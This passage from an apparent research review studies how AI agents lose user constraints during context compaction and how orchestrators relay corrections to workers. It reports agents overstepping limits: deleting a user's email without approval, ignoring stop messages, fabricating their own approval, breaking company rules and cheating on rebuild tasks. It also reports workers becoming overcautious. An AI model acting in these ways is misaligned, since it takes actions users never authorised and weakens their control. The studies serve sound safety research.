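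Gizmodo reports that the agent apologised, saying it remembered the instruction and had violated it. This is weak evidence against Yue's account. The agent wrote the apology after the event, apparently in reply to her complaint, and a model's explanation of its earlier behaviour can fit the current conversation without being accurate. The text of the compaction summary would show whether the instruction was lost.

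Compaction is also a poor explanation for the ignored stop messages, since they arrived while the deletions were under way. These messages were corrections, whereas the instruction to wait was part of the original request. OpenClaw may have queued the stop messages until the agent finished its current turn, or the agent may have read them and carried on. According to Tom's Hardware, readers told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in command, the single word "stop". If so, her longer messages may have reached the model as ordinary text.

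An orchestrator could lose an approval rule in the same way, and would then mislead every worker it briefed, though Yue's posts don't mention an orchestrator or workers.

### How often summaries drop a side constraint

Wang and colleagues cite the incident as the motivation for ConPACT, a set of tests for side constraints. Their definition includes both preferences and strict requirements, which continue to apply later in the session until the user revises or revokes them or their scope ends.

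They wrote 15 examples of five types:

- **Action:** what the system may do, such as drafting emails but never sending them.
- **Information:** what it may reveal or pass on, such as the user's name.
- **Process:** how it must work, such as searching the web before answering.
- **Preference:** which of several acceptable options to choose, such as metric units.
- **Output:** what the reply must look like, such as bullet points only.

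The researchers inserted each constraint into 50 long histories from each of three settings, for 750 trials per setting: ordinary chat, work with tools, and research that follows a single request. In the standard version, the constraint appears in the user's first message, introduced by "For the rest of this session", so the results concern standing instructions given at the start of a session, not corrections made mid-task.

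After compaction, GPT-5.4 judged whether each summary still stated the constraint. It agreed with a human on all 50 summaries checked. The table shows the percentage of constraints that were still stated.

| Compaction method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LLMLingua-2, which deletes less important words | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, general prompt | 12.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
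| Qwen3-30B-A3B, general prompt | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, general prompt | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, prompt with a section for constraints | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, general prompt | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, prompt with a section for constraints | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

The paper's headline average retention of 17% matches the plain average of these 24 results. It combines the four set-ups with open-weight models, which average 9%, with GPT-5.4-mini, which averages about 50%, although its tests used longer histories and fewer trials. The 17% figure isn't an estimate for current coding tools, which mostly use stronger models than any in the table.

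The chat results probably also exaggerate the problem. The researchers joined an average of 128 separate conversations to reach 100,000 tokens, so it was somewhat reasonable for a summariser to treat a remark in the first one as out of date. But the research histories were continuous, and the open-weight models lost most constraints in those too.

The position of a constraint strongly affected whether it was kept. In the tool-use setting, gpt-oss-120b with the constraints section kept 36% of constraints in the first message, 57% of those in the middle and 80% of those in the last user message. A recent correction is therefore more likely to survive than a rule from the start of the session, but it doesn't stay recent, and an orchestrator may compact its history many times before the job ends.

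Labelling a constraint as important helped a little. When the user hadn't said how long the constraint applied, the label raised the same model's retention from 24.4% to 38.3%. Repeating a constraint also helped, with most of the gain in the first ten repetitions.

The researchers also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real GitHub issues (bug reports or requests for changes), such as an instruction to ignore certain error messages. Coding agents had worked on these issues with the constraints in view. No method retained more than 28.6% of them. Keeping only the last five turns retained 17.5%, far more than in the artificial histories, because agents sometimes restated the constraint as they worked.

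These are initial requests too. The histories appear to cover most or all of the work on each issue, so a summariser may have left out some constraints because the work they applied to was finished.

### From a missing instruction to a deleted email

A missing constraint does harm only if the agent then breaks it. To measure this, Wang and colleagues recreated Yue's situation with gpt-oss-120b and a test mailbox of 460 emails. The simulated user asked the agent to suggest deletions but added "don't act until I tell you to". When the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it. The user then said "Keep going" or something similar and never approved a deletion.

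The researchers ran the agent 20 times up to the point of compaction, then continued each run with five different phrases, which gave 100 sessions. The agent deleted mail in none of the sessions before compaction and in 30 afterwards. When the user restated the constraint in the first message after compaction, it deleted mail in 13.

The summary kept the constraint in 25 of the 100 sessions and dropped it in 75. Deletions occurred in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary dropped the constraint, a violation rate of 37%, and in two of the 25 where the constraint remained, a rate of 8%.

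Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, made a similar comparison with standing rules for company assistants, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. The agent received the rule at the start, did some routine work and then got a request it could fulfil only by breaking the rule. A program checked whether the agent took the forbidden action. Across nine tasks and seven models, no agent broke a rule when the original history was still in context. When the history had been compacted before the request, agents broke rules in 30% of runs.

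| Study | Violations when the summary dropped the rule | Violations when the summary kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, inbox test | 37% of 75 sessions | 8% of 25 sessions |
| Chen, company rules | 38% of 315 runs | 0% of 90 runs |

Chen's counts in the table come from five of the seven models and include conditions meant to make the loss more likely. When three other models judged 81 compaction runs, the split was almost the same, with violations in 40% of the runs that had lost the rule and in none of the 18 that had kept it.

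Summaries that keep a rule might also be better in other ways, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that the missing rule caused the violations. Chen therefore edited the summaries for one model, GLM-5.1. The model broke the rules in 60% of runs when the summary left them out, and in none after Chen put them back into the same summary.

The close match between 37% and 38% is probably a coincidence, because the tasks were so different. How often an agent breaks a rule missing from its context depends on what it would have done without the rule. In Chen's tasks, agents that had never received the rule took the forbidden action in 47% of runs. Compaction had much less effect on rules that models tend to follow without being told, such as not revealing someone's social security number, than on arbitrary company rules, such as a spending limit. Most mid-task corrections resemble the arbitrary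 rules, because a developer has little reason to forbid something the agent wouldn't have done.

### Why keeping the rule was enough in one study

In Chen's experiment, the agent always obeyed a rule that survived summarisation, but in the inbox test, the agent sometimes deleted mail even when the latest message contained the constraint. The difference in the table is weak evidence by itself because each summary was used in five sessions, so the 25 sessions with the constraint presumably used only five summaries. The 13 violations after the restatement are stronger evidence.

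The most likely reason is that the inbox agent had many more chances to go wrong. Chen's agents had to respond to one request with one action, just after compaction. The inbox agent could continue for hundreds of turns, with the user repeatedly telling it to keep going. At a hypothetical risk of 0.3% per turn, about 14% of 50-turn sessions would include a deletion, so an agent can follow an instruction almost every time and still break it in a noticeable share of long sessions.

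Another experiment by Wang and colleagues supports this explanation. They gave gpt-oss-120b, the model from the inbox test, a single request after compaction and let it use tools freely. It complied 99.7% of the time when the constraint was placed just before the request, and 31.8% of the time when it had only the compacted history.

The inbox task was also more ambiguous than Chen's, where the rules plainly forbade what the user then requested. The inbox agent was already listing emails to delete, and it could mistake "Keep going" for permission. In one failed session, it wrote its own statement of approval and deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time.

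Most of Chen's agents were stronger models than gpt-oss-120b, which may also explain part of the gap. Neither study tested the same agents on both kinds of task.

Preventing compaction is not enough, because an instruction can also be too far back in the text to have much effect. In ConPACT's multiple-choice test, where guessing would score 50%, gpt-oss-120b complied 65.1% of the time in the tool-use setting when the constraint was at the start of an uncompacted history. When the constraint came after the summary, just before the question, the model complied over 95% of the time with every compaction method.

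LLMLingua-2 retained 0.8% of the constraints from GitHub issues, yet the model chose the compliant answer 80.2% of the time. Many of those constraints probably require what a sensible programmer would do anyway.

Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it, much as an orchestrator writes for a worker. However well the second model follows instructions, it can't make up for a rule that the first left out. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek-V4-Flash's.

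### Stronger agents on longer jobs

In October 2026, Salle and colleagues tested more capable agents on jobs that took hours. The jobs were to reproduce machine-learning papers, rebuild existing programs from scratch and train small language models. The agents used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenCode, an open-source coding tool. The agents compacted their histories repeatedly, except for Gemini, which rarely reached the limit.

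Starting compaction at 160,000 tokens rather than 380,000 made no measurable difference to task scores for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse on the papers when compaction began earlier. Judged by task scores alone, compaction looks fairly harmless for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the two models with the largest context windows.

But the researchers found that summarisation clearly removed constraints, even though the summarisation prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. The agents that rebuilt programs had three rules in their initial request: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth, and 2.65 from the thirtieth.

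| Model | Average number of rules missing, out of three | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

Some of the rise in dropped rules over time may be due to differences in how often the models compacted. With the limit at 160,000 tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged about five compactions per run and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28. The later summaries therefore come mostly from the models that compact more often, which also drop more rules. This does not affect the loss at the first compaction.

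The study doesn't show that the missing rules led to cheating, because the agents that cheated had started before their first compaction. Salle and colleagues suggest that an agent already breaking a rule may be less likely to restate it.

Their last analysis is the most relevant to human corrections. They took 44 real Claude Code sessions from SWE-chat, the collection of developers' logs, and found 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction and that still applied. The next summary kept 81% of them, or about 75% when judged by a model from a different family.

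That is much better than ConPACT's results. The sessions were continuous, the constraints applied to the current work, and users may have stated many of them shortly before compaction. The judge also accepted constraints that the summary clearly implied, whereas ConPACT's judge required the summary to state them.

Summaries dropped 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. These rates suggest that, in the developer's correction, "Fix the tests inside the module" would probably survive a compaction, while "Stop changing the public API" would have roughly a one-in-three chance of being lost. The estimate is rough because the sample is small and Salle and colleagues didn't separate mid-task corrections from instructions in the first message. They also didn't measure what the agents did afterwards.

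Summaries probably lose bans more often than other instructions because a summary mostly lists what remains to be done. The agent can also recover a feature requirement from the code it has written, but code rarely shows what someone asked the agent not to do.

### Keeping constraints out of the summary

Explicitly asking the summariser to preserve every lasting constraint helps only partly. When Wang and colleagues added this request, retention in the chat setting rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3. They got much better results by giving the job to a separate model.

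This model, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-9B, checks each user message for lasting constraints as it arrives. It also sees the assistant's previous reply, so it can interpret a message such as "do that going forward". It writes each constraint as one sentence in a list, which the software places after every summary. The list contained 90.3% to 95.1% of the constraints across the three settings, and adding it to the compacted history raised compliance from about 54% to between 93.4% and 96.3%. Processing a full chat history took at most 13 seconds.

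The extractor would probably do worse with the developer's correction. Its instructions are to skip one-off corrections, anything that applies only to the current task, and doubtful cases. It has to judge whether an instruction would still apply if the user raised an unrelated question several turns later. "Ask me before touching billing" might pass, but "Stop changing the public API" could easily seem to apply only to the current task. The test constraints were much easier to recognise because they were explicitly worded to apply for the rest of the session.

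The extractor also rewords what the user said, so it could weaken a ban as an orchestrator can. Wang and colleagues describe how the extractor adds constraints to the list but not how it removes them. If the developer later allowed one function to be renamed, the list might contain both the old ban and the new exception, or the extractor might miss the exception.

Under Chen's remedy, constraint pinning, the software keeps the rule out of the text to be summarised and puts it back word for word after each compaction. With pinning, none of the seven models broke a rule in the main experiment. The pinned text took up about 47 tokens, and a rule still held when the researcher pinned it among 15 irrelevant ones.

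In a test with three models, pinning a rule didn't make the agents too cautious. They completed 99% of permitted actions with the rule pinned, compared with 90% when it was just part of the conversation.

Pinning works only if the software can identify what to pin. Chen used rules that could be quoted in a sentence, and says the method can't handle implicit constraints. A correction such as "Not that one" would be useless if pinned verbatim, because its meaning depends on messages that compaction removes. Pinned text, like the extractor's list, needs updating when the human changes their mind. The inbox test also suggests that an agent may break a rule that is still in its context.

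Two simpler protections in Chen's experiments wouldn't help much with corrections. Rules in the system message survived because the software didn't compact that message, but a user typing into the chat usually can't add to it. A compaction method that always keeps the oldest turn also prevented violations, but corrections come in later turns, which it doesn't always keep.

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, suggest that the software keep a list of the user's constraints and have a model check, after each compaction, that the summary contains all of them. If any were missing, the software would block or repair the summary. Shah and Kathrotia treat delegation to a worker as the same kind of transfer as compaction, so the list could also supply text for briefs. The check still relies on a model to judge whether "avoid API changes" preserves a ban.

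Shah and Kathrotia also suspect that the loss comes from rewriting a history, not from shortening it. ConPACT partly contradicts this, since keeping only the last five turns lost almost every inserted constraint without rewriting anything. The loss probably depends on which text the software cuts. ConPACT's tool-use histories contained an average of nine user messages in 100,000 tokens, so a system could keep them all in full without using much space and cut old tool output instead. In a long chat with hundreds of user messages, it would have to be more selective.

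### When a memory loses its source

After the deletions, Yue's agent told her that it had saved a hard rule in its memory to show the plan and get explicit approval before acting. Many agents keep such notes from one session to the next, and a model writes them by condensing earlier conversations. Even if a note preserves the content of what was said, it may no longer show who said it or what it may be used for.

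Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, use the term "authority collapse" for when an agent's memory keeps a claim but loses whether its source had the authority to make it. For example, a user might say that they live in Seattle, or an outside document might claim it. An agent should update the user's profile only in the first case, but both can produce the memory "The user lives in Seattle". To test for this, the researchers wrote 350 pairs of histories containing the same claim, which came from the user in one history and from a source that couldn't authorise the later action in the other.

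In tests of seven ways of writing memories with seven models, some memories lost their source's restrictions in 48 of the 49 combinations. The remaining combination avoided the problem only because it stored none of the unauthorised claims. On average, 17.8% of the unauthorised claims became memories with too much authority. The systems stored only 26% of those claims, so about two thirds of the ones they stored had lost their restrictions.

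When the researchers gave agents such memories without source labels, the agents took an unauthorised action in 50.3% of cases on average.

The study covers facts, preferences and suggestions, not corrections, but one of its seven categories, in which the assistant's suggestion becomes the user's decision, matters for approval rules. Suppose the orchestrator in the invented example had written "I could update the billing code next" and the developer never answered. The update might later appear in memory as the developer's decision. If the orchestrator then briefed a worker from that memory, the worker would think the developer had agreed, even if it knew about the approval rule.

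In a test that covered everything from writing memories to acting on them, a model identified the message that each memory came from, and the software stored a matching label. With these labels, unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to zero, while the agent's completion rate on permitted tasks stayed at about 40%.

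## Forwarding a correction word for word or summarising it

An orchestrator that still has a correction in its context window can send the workers the human's exact words, its own version, or both. In 2025 LangChain, which makes software for building agents, published a benchmark in which a supervising model's rewording seemed to lower accuracy. One of LangChain's remedies was to let the model forward text unchanged. That text was passing from the workers to the user, so applying the result to corrections passing from the user to the workers is an inference.

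### LangChain's supervisor and swarm

In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Architectures*, Fu-Hinthorn compared three designs, all running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. In the first, a single agent had every tool and instruction. In the supervisor design, one model received the user's messages, delegated the work and wrote all the replies, much like an orchestrator. In the swarm, workers handed the conversation to one another, and whichever worker was active answered the user directly.

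The tasks were 100 retail customer-service cases from τ-bench, an existing benchmark. To test how irrelevant context affected each design, LangChain added up to six unrelated subject areas, such as pharmacy and restaurants, each with 19 tools and its own instructions.

The single agent did slightly better than the others with one irrelevant area, but its score fell sharply with two or more. The swarm scored slightly higher than the supervisor throughout and used fewer tokens. The post shows the scores only in charts and has the placeholder "XYZ" where it should name the metric, so the exact size of the gap is unclear.

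Fu-Hinthorn blames the gap on "translation". In the supervisor design, workers can't answer the user, so the supervisor restates their answers and sometimes gets them wrong. He inferred this from looking at the runs and didn't test it separately.

The supervisor had done much worse in LangChain's first attempt. The developers then gave it a tool called `forward_message`, which sends a worker's reply to the user without the supervisor rewriting it. They also removed the supervisor's handoff messages from what the workers saw, and tried different names for the delegation tool. Together, these changes raised performance by nearly 50%, but the contribution of forwarding alone is unknown.

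The tool's design is still useful for corrections. The supervisor decides whether to forward a reply, but the software copies the text, so the supervisor can't soften it. A similar tool could pass corrections from the user down to the workers. The orchestrator would choose one of the user's messages and the workers who should receive it, and the software would insert the text.

Forwarding a worker's reply to a customer is only partly comparable to forwarding a correction to a worker, because the reply is already written for the customer. A human writes a correction for the orchestrator, which has the conversation in its context, so a worker without that context may not understand an exact copy.

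### Giving lower orchestrators the original task

Some systems pass the user's text down as well. *HTN-Orchestrate* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system in which a planner divides the user's question into subtasks and gives each one to a local orchestrator with its own workers. Each local orchestrator receives the original task, its own objective, descriptions of the larger subtasks above it, and summaries of any earlier results it needs.

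A local orchestrator can therefore compare its objective with the user's request, which might have prevented the mix-up over *The Night We Met* in the search study.

The user's exact words may not reach the workers, because another model writes each worker's assignment. The paper's appendix lists "original constraints" among the inputs for research workers, but it doesn't specify whether these are in the user's own words.

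If a plan fails, a model in the system collects the facts found so far, each with an exact supporting quotation and a source. The planner then builds a new plan from the original task and those facts. An orchestrator that re-planned the orders module this way would be less likely to build on its own earlier misreading.

But it would also need the correction. Deng and colleagues tested the system on questions that no user changed partway through. If a developer bans API changes but the stored task is still "Overhaul the orders module", every new plan will start from the outdated instruction. A system that gives its workers the original task should add later corrections to it and make clear that they take priority.

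With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as its model, HTN-Orchestrate correctly answered 89.7% of the questions in BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, compared with 87.3% for a main agent with parallel workers. On 200 of the questions, the researchers removed three features in turn: planning based on earlier results, the local orchestrators, and rebuilding failed plans. Each removal lowered accuracy from 92.0% by 1.5 to 2.5 points, or three to five questions. They did not test the local orchestrators without the original task, so they did not measure how much it helped.

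### Updating a worker that has already started

PORCHESTRA, the system described in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, comes closer to a mid-task correction, because its workers can pause and request new instructions. Each request includes the worker's status and supporting evidence. The orchestrator can respond with `revise_task`, which changes the subtask or adds background, tools or extra steps. The software records the change in the worker's history, and the worker resumes without losing the information it has gathered.

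Letting the orchestrator revise a worker's subtask seems valuable. On Gaia2, a benchmark of everyday digital tasks, success fell by 10.2 percentage points when the orchestrator could not do this. It fell less when the orchestrator could not change the worker's background information (7.8), tools (7.1) or number of steps (6.3).

Some Gaia2 tasks require the agent to adapt to new information, such as a reply to an email. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash workers, PORCHESTRA completed 46.9% of these tasks, compared with 37.5% for a single agent and 24.1% for a system that could give new instructions only to new workers. The new information came from a simulated environment, not from a user objecting to the work, and the researchers didn't measure how accurately the orchestrator passed it on.

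`revise_task` also reaches only a worker that has paused. A worker that is still renaming functions wouldn't ask for a revision, because it has no sign that anything is wrong. The software would have to interrupt it to deliver the developer's ban in time.

In one published run, a worker had both the user's request and the orchestrator's revisions. The user had asked the system to schedule a meeting with a woman called Deniz at a wine bar and e-mail her about it. If she confirmed within three minutes, the system was to book a cab and notify some colleagues; otherwise, it was to do nothing more.

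E-mails from other people arrived first. The orchestrator instructed the worker to check whether Deniz "or someone on her behalf" had confirmed, although the user had mentioned only Deniz. When Deniz's reply came, the worker concluded that the three-minute deadline had passed and requested guidance. In the published part of its answer, the orchestrator instructed the worker to book the cab if Deniz had confirmed, and left out the deadline.

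The evaluator accepted the outcome, so the reply was presumably in time. Still, the worker brought up the deadline when the orchestrator didn't, and it could do so because it had received the user's condition. It then followed the orchestrator's answer. Forwarding the user's words may help a worker detect a problem but not be enough to make it reject the orchestrator's version.

Under the orchestrator's standing instructions for Gaia2, the original task stays in force and later notifications add to it. This suits an e-mail from Deniz, but not a correction like "Stop changing the public API", which cancels part of what the worker is already doing.

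### What Anthropic and Cognition advise

In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025), Anthropic's engineers favour detailed briefs. They say each worker needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries.

In one system, the orchestrator's briefs were too short. When it wrote only "research the semiconductor shortage", one worker studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Forwarding a user's short request to all three could have caused the same confusion, because they would have received the same text without instructions for dividing the job.

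In that system, the orchestrator waited for each group of workers to finish and couldn't steer them while they ran, so a correction would have had to wait. Claude Code has since made it possible to message running workers. For results that workers send back, Anthropic recommended saving code and reports as files and giving the orchestrator a reference to them, which avoids a "game of telephone".

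*Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025), from Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, argued that workers need far more than a brief or a copy of the original task. In its hypothetical example, an orchestrator divides up the work of cloning Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. One worker misunderstands and builds a background like that of Super Mario Bros., and another makes a bird that moves incorrectly.

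Giving both workers the original request may not be enough. Yan pointed out that in a real product, the user has usually exchanged several messages with the agent, and the agent has looked things up, before it divides the task. Any of those details can affect what the request means, so he recommended sharing the full record of what each agent has seen and done, not just individual messages. This argument applies even more strongly to corrections, which often refer to something earlier.

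Even with complete records, workers running at the same time could still make conflicting choices, such as drawing the bird and the background in different styles. Yan preferred a single agent that works through the job in order. That would also remove the need to relay corrections, but parts of the job could no longer run in parallel.

Ten months later, Yan's *Multi-Agents* (2026) took a more favourable view of multi-agent systems. Cognition now had a version of Devin that managed other Devins, although Yan still found that systems worked best when only one agent at a time made changes. He now advised sharing as much context as possible. When a cheaper model consulted a stronger one, Cognition gave the stronger model the whole context, because a selection might leave out something it needed.

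But its code reviewer worked best with no shared context. Yan explains that models use details less well when given a long history, and that a reviewer that hasn't seen the user's instructions is freer to flag problems with them. The coding agent, which has the instructions, then decides which review findings to act on.

That arrangement is good for finding ordinary bugs, but a reviewer that hasn't been given the API ban can't enforce it. A second check against the user's corrections would cover the ban without giving the reviewer the whole history.

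Yan also found that managers tend to give over-detailed instructions about code they don't know well, and wrongly assume that their workers know what they know. A manager that makes this assumption could easily send a worker "Don't do that again" with no explanation.

Both companies sell the systems they describe, and neither account compares forwarding a correction with summarising it. Yan lists how to pass on context "without drowning the receiver" as an unsolved problem.

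### What the human's own words preserve

Forwarding a correction word for word preserves its strength. "Stop changing the public API" can't turn into "avoid unnecessary API changes" if no model rewrites it. Direct forwarding also keeps any exceptions the human made and adds none. When a strong model rewrote repeatedly in a chain, it lost facts mainly in the first rewrite, so copying the correction directly removes the riskiest step.

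If the software labels the text as the user's, the worker can also tell who made the decision, which matters when instructions conflict. Suppose the orchestrator later tells the worker to rename another public function. A worker that attributes the ban to the orchestrator will probably treat the new instruction as replacing it, whereas one that can see the ban came from the user has a reason to check first.

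Forwarding the user's exact words may also help a worker catch the orchestrator's misinterpretation. If the orchestrator picks the wrong meaning of "Fix the tests inside the module", a worker with the original sentence could notice the other meaning, while a worker with only the orchestrator's version would have no reason to question it.

Word-for-word forwarding only works if the copy is exact. A model that quotes from memory may tidy up the wording, or quote from a compacted history that has already changed it, so the software should insert the stored message itself.

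### Objections to forwarding

Some corrections make no sense without context. A worker can do little with "Don't do that again" unless it is also given what "that" refers to. If it guesses, it may stop doing something harmless and repeat the mistake.

A PORCHESTRA run shows how a missing reference affects a worker. The task was to find the postal code with the lowest property crime rate. The orchestrator already had the rates for 18 codes, but it told a worker only that it had looked up "many" of them. The worker found rates for the remaining 12 codes, the lowest of which was 12.17. It then paused to ask for the earlier results, which included a lower rate, 3.44.

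This worker could tell that figures were missing because the brief mentioned them. A worker told "Don't do that again" might assume the message was about its last action. The orchestrator can fix this by attaching whatever the correction refers to, such as the rejected edit or its own previous message. It could attach the wrong thing, but the worker would at least see what the orchestrator had chosen.

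Many corrections concern only one worker. If a developer complains about the wording of an error message, the worker on the database doesn't need to know. This is a reason to choose recipients carefully, but not to reword the correction.

The choice is harder when one message contains instructions for several workers. An orchestrator could send each worker only its part, but this might separate an exception from its rule. If the message is short, it is safer to send each worker all of it with a note about which parts apply.

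Privacy is the best reason to change the wording of a correction. Suppose the developer had written, "Ask me before touching billing, because Priya is in hospital and nobody else can check it." A worker doesn't need to know about Priya's health, and might repeat it in a public code comment or send it to an outside service. The orchestrator should remove the private detail, mark the omission and keep the useful part of the reason, which is that the only person who can check billing changes is away.

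Forwarding can also make a worker too cautious. A worker that reads "Ask me before touching billing" might stop whenever it sees the word "invoice", even in a comment. Pinned rules didn't stop Chen's agents from carrying out permitted actions, but those rules were clear, so this is only weak evidence that a vague correction wouldn't.

A note naming the files that count as billing would prevent many needless stops. The orchestrator could also collect similar questions and ask the developer once. A few unnecessary questions usually do less harm than one unwanted change to a payment system.

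A further objection to forwarding, which follows from Yan's point about conflicting choices, is that several workers may interpret the same ambiguous correction differently. One might edit the test files while another changes the module to suit the old tests. If the orchestrator interprets the correction once, it will at least give every worker the same instruction, and the human will have only one misunderstanding to correct if that interpretation is wrong.

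This is a strong reason for the orchestrator to give its own reading, but it doesn't justify withholding the original. If the two plausible readings lead to very different work, the orchestrator should ask the human before sending anything except an order to pause.

### The cost of forwarding

If an orchestrator sends a 60-token correction to 12 workers, they receive 720 tokens in total. If it sends each of them a 40,000-token conversation to help them understand the correction, the total is 480,000 tokens, about 667 times as many.

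Some useful options fall between forwarding a correction word for word and summarising it. The table assumes that the orchestrator needs 150 tokens to explain how it interprets the correction, and that the part of the conversation the correction refers to is 1,000 tokens long.

| What each worker receives | Tokens per worker | Tokens for 12 workers |
|---|---|---|
| The correction | 60 | 720 |
| The correction and the orchestrator's reading | 210 | 2,520 |
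| The correction, the reading and the relevant part of the conversation | 1,210 | 14,520 |
| The whole conversation | 40,000 | 480,000 |

Forwarding a correction word for word adds little text to the worker's prompt. Almost all of the added text is the context the correction refers to, and an orchestrator that can identify the relevant part can leave out most of that context.

The real totals are higher, because a worker's model reprocesses its context at every step. Over 50 steps, the 12 workers would process 36,000 tokens in total if sent only the correction, and 24 million if sent the whole conversation. Providers often charge less for recently processed text, but sending only the correction is still far cheaper.

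In 2025, Anthropic estimated that agents used about four times as many tokens as chats, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. Another 720 tokens will barely change the total for a system that already uses so many, but another 480,000 could matter, especially if the user sends several corrections.

Besides costing more money, sharing the full conversation may make workers perform worse. GPT-4o did worse in LangChain's benchmark when a single agent had to deal with several irrelevant subject areas, and Cognition's reviewer benefited from a short context. Twelve workers given a full conversation might find more in it to misunderstand. Sharing everything makes most sense when the orchestrator can't tell which parts matter, or when a wrong guess would do serious damage.

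### Three ways to write the API and billing brief

The invented developer's correction shows how the options differ in practice. All three briefs below are for the worker that is updating the rest of the program, including the billing code, to match the renamed functions. The first is an exact copy:

> Stop changing the public API. Fix the tests inside the module, and ask me before touching billing.

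Forwarding the message word for word preserves the ban, the approval rule and the urgency of "stop". But the worker may start fixing tests that another worker already has. It may also take "me" to mean the orchestrator, and it probably can't ask the user directly. It also gets no instructions for its half-finished updates to the new function names.

The second is a careful summary:

> Don't change any public function. Leave the billing code alone until I tell you that the user has approved a change. Another worker is fixing the tests. Keep updating the rest of the program to use the new function names.

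This is much easier to follow. It keeps the ban firm, gives the worker a way to get approval and prevents duplicate work on the tests. In the last sentence, however, the orchestrator decides to keep the new names. The developer objected to the renaming and never agreed to this, but the worker can't tell that the decision was the orchestrator's. If the orchestrator guessed wrong, the worker will use the unwanted names in more of the program.

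The third version puts the human's words beside the orchestrator's reading:

> The user sent this after noticing the renamed public functions: "Stop changing the public API. Fix the tests inside the module, and ask me before touching billing." For your part of the work, I take this to mean that you shouldn't change any public function and should stop editing the billing code now. If you need a billing change, report it and wait while I ask the user. Another worker is fixing the tests. The user hasn't said whether the old function names should come back, so pause your updates to the new names until I find out. If my reading conflicts with the user's words, stop and tell me.

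This version keeps the original wording and gives the worker instructions for acting on it. It also separates the orchestrator's interpretation from the user's decision and shows the question that the summary obscured.

Forwarding the quotation can still fail if the orchestrator sends it to the wrong workers or too late. A worker may also ignore the quotation and follow the more specific instructions below it, much as the wine-bar worker deferred to its orchestrator. An overcautious worker might instead report every small difference between the quotation and the instructions. Compaction of the worker's own history could also remove the quotation, so the software should pin it there as well.

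Labelling a guess may not be enough to make a worker treat it with caution. In another PORCHESTRA run, a worker needed help finding an official website. The orchestrator wrote that it was "likely" academic-writing.org but still told the worker to search there. The site belonged to an essay-writing service, and the task ran out of time. This is why the third brief pauses the updates to the new names instead of just calling the names uncertain.

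### Untested ways of checking a correction

The combined brief appears to be untested. The nearest evidence comes from the reports that PORCHESTRA's workers send to the orchestrator, which contain the worker's view of the situation, its request and exact extracts from its tools' output. The researchers removed each part in turn on Gaia2, and success fell the most without the extracts. They attributed this to the orchestrator no longer being able to check whether the report was reliable.

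A worker could benefit in the same way from seeing the user's exact words beside the orchestrator's reading. But those reports go up to the orchestrator, and their evidence is factual, such as e-mails and search results. An orchestrator can also reject a worker's request, whereas a worker usually treats the orchestrator's reading as an order.

The worker could also restate the correction before it continues. It might reply, "I won't change any public function, and I'll report any billing change I need and wait for approval." If it replied instead that it would "keep API changes small", someone could catch the misunderstanding before it affected the code. This doesn't appear to have been tested for relayed corrections either.

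HTN-Orchestrate does something similar for finished work. Its researchers list each constraint in a question and mark whether the evidence supports it, contradicts it or leaves it unresolved. A coding worker could report on the API ban and the billing rule in the same way. Deng and colleagues don't measure how much the list helps, and their constraints are clues for finding an answer rather than limits on what the system may do.

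An orchestrator that has misread the correction would probably approve a worker's restatement that repeats the mistake. The restatement should therefore go to the human, or to a separate model that has the human's message and the context it refers to but not the orchestrator's reading. Asking the human to check 12 restatements would defeat much of the purpose of delegating, so it makes sense to reserve human checks for bans and approval rules where a mistake would be hard to undo.
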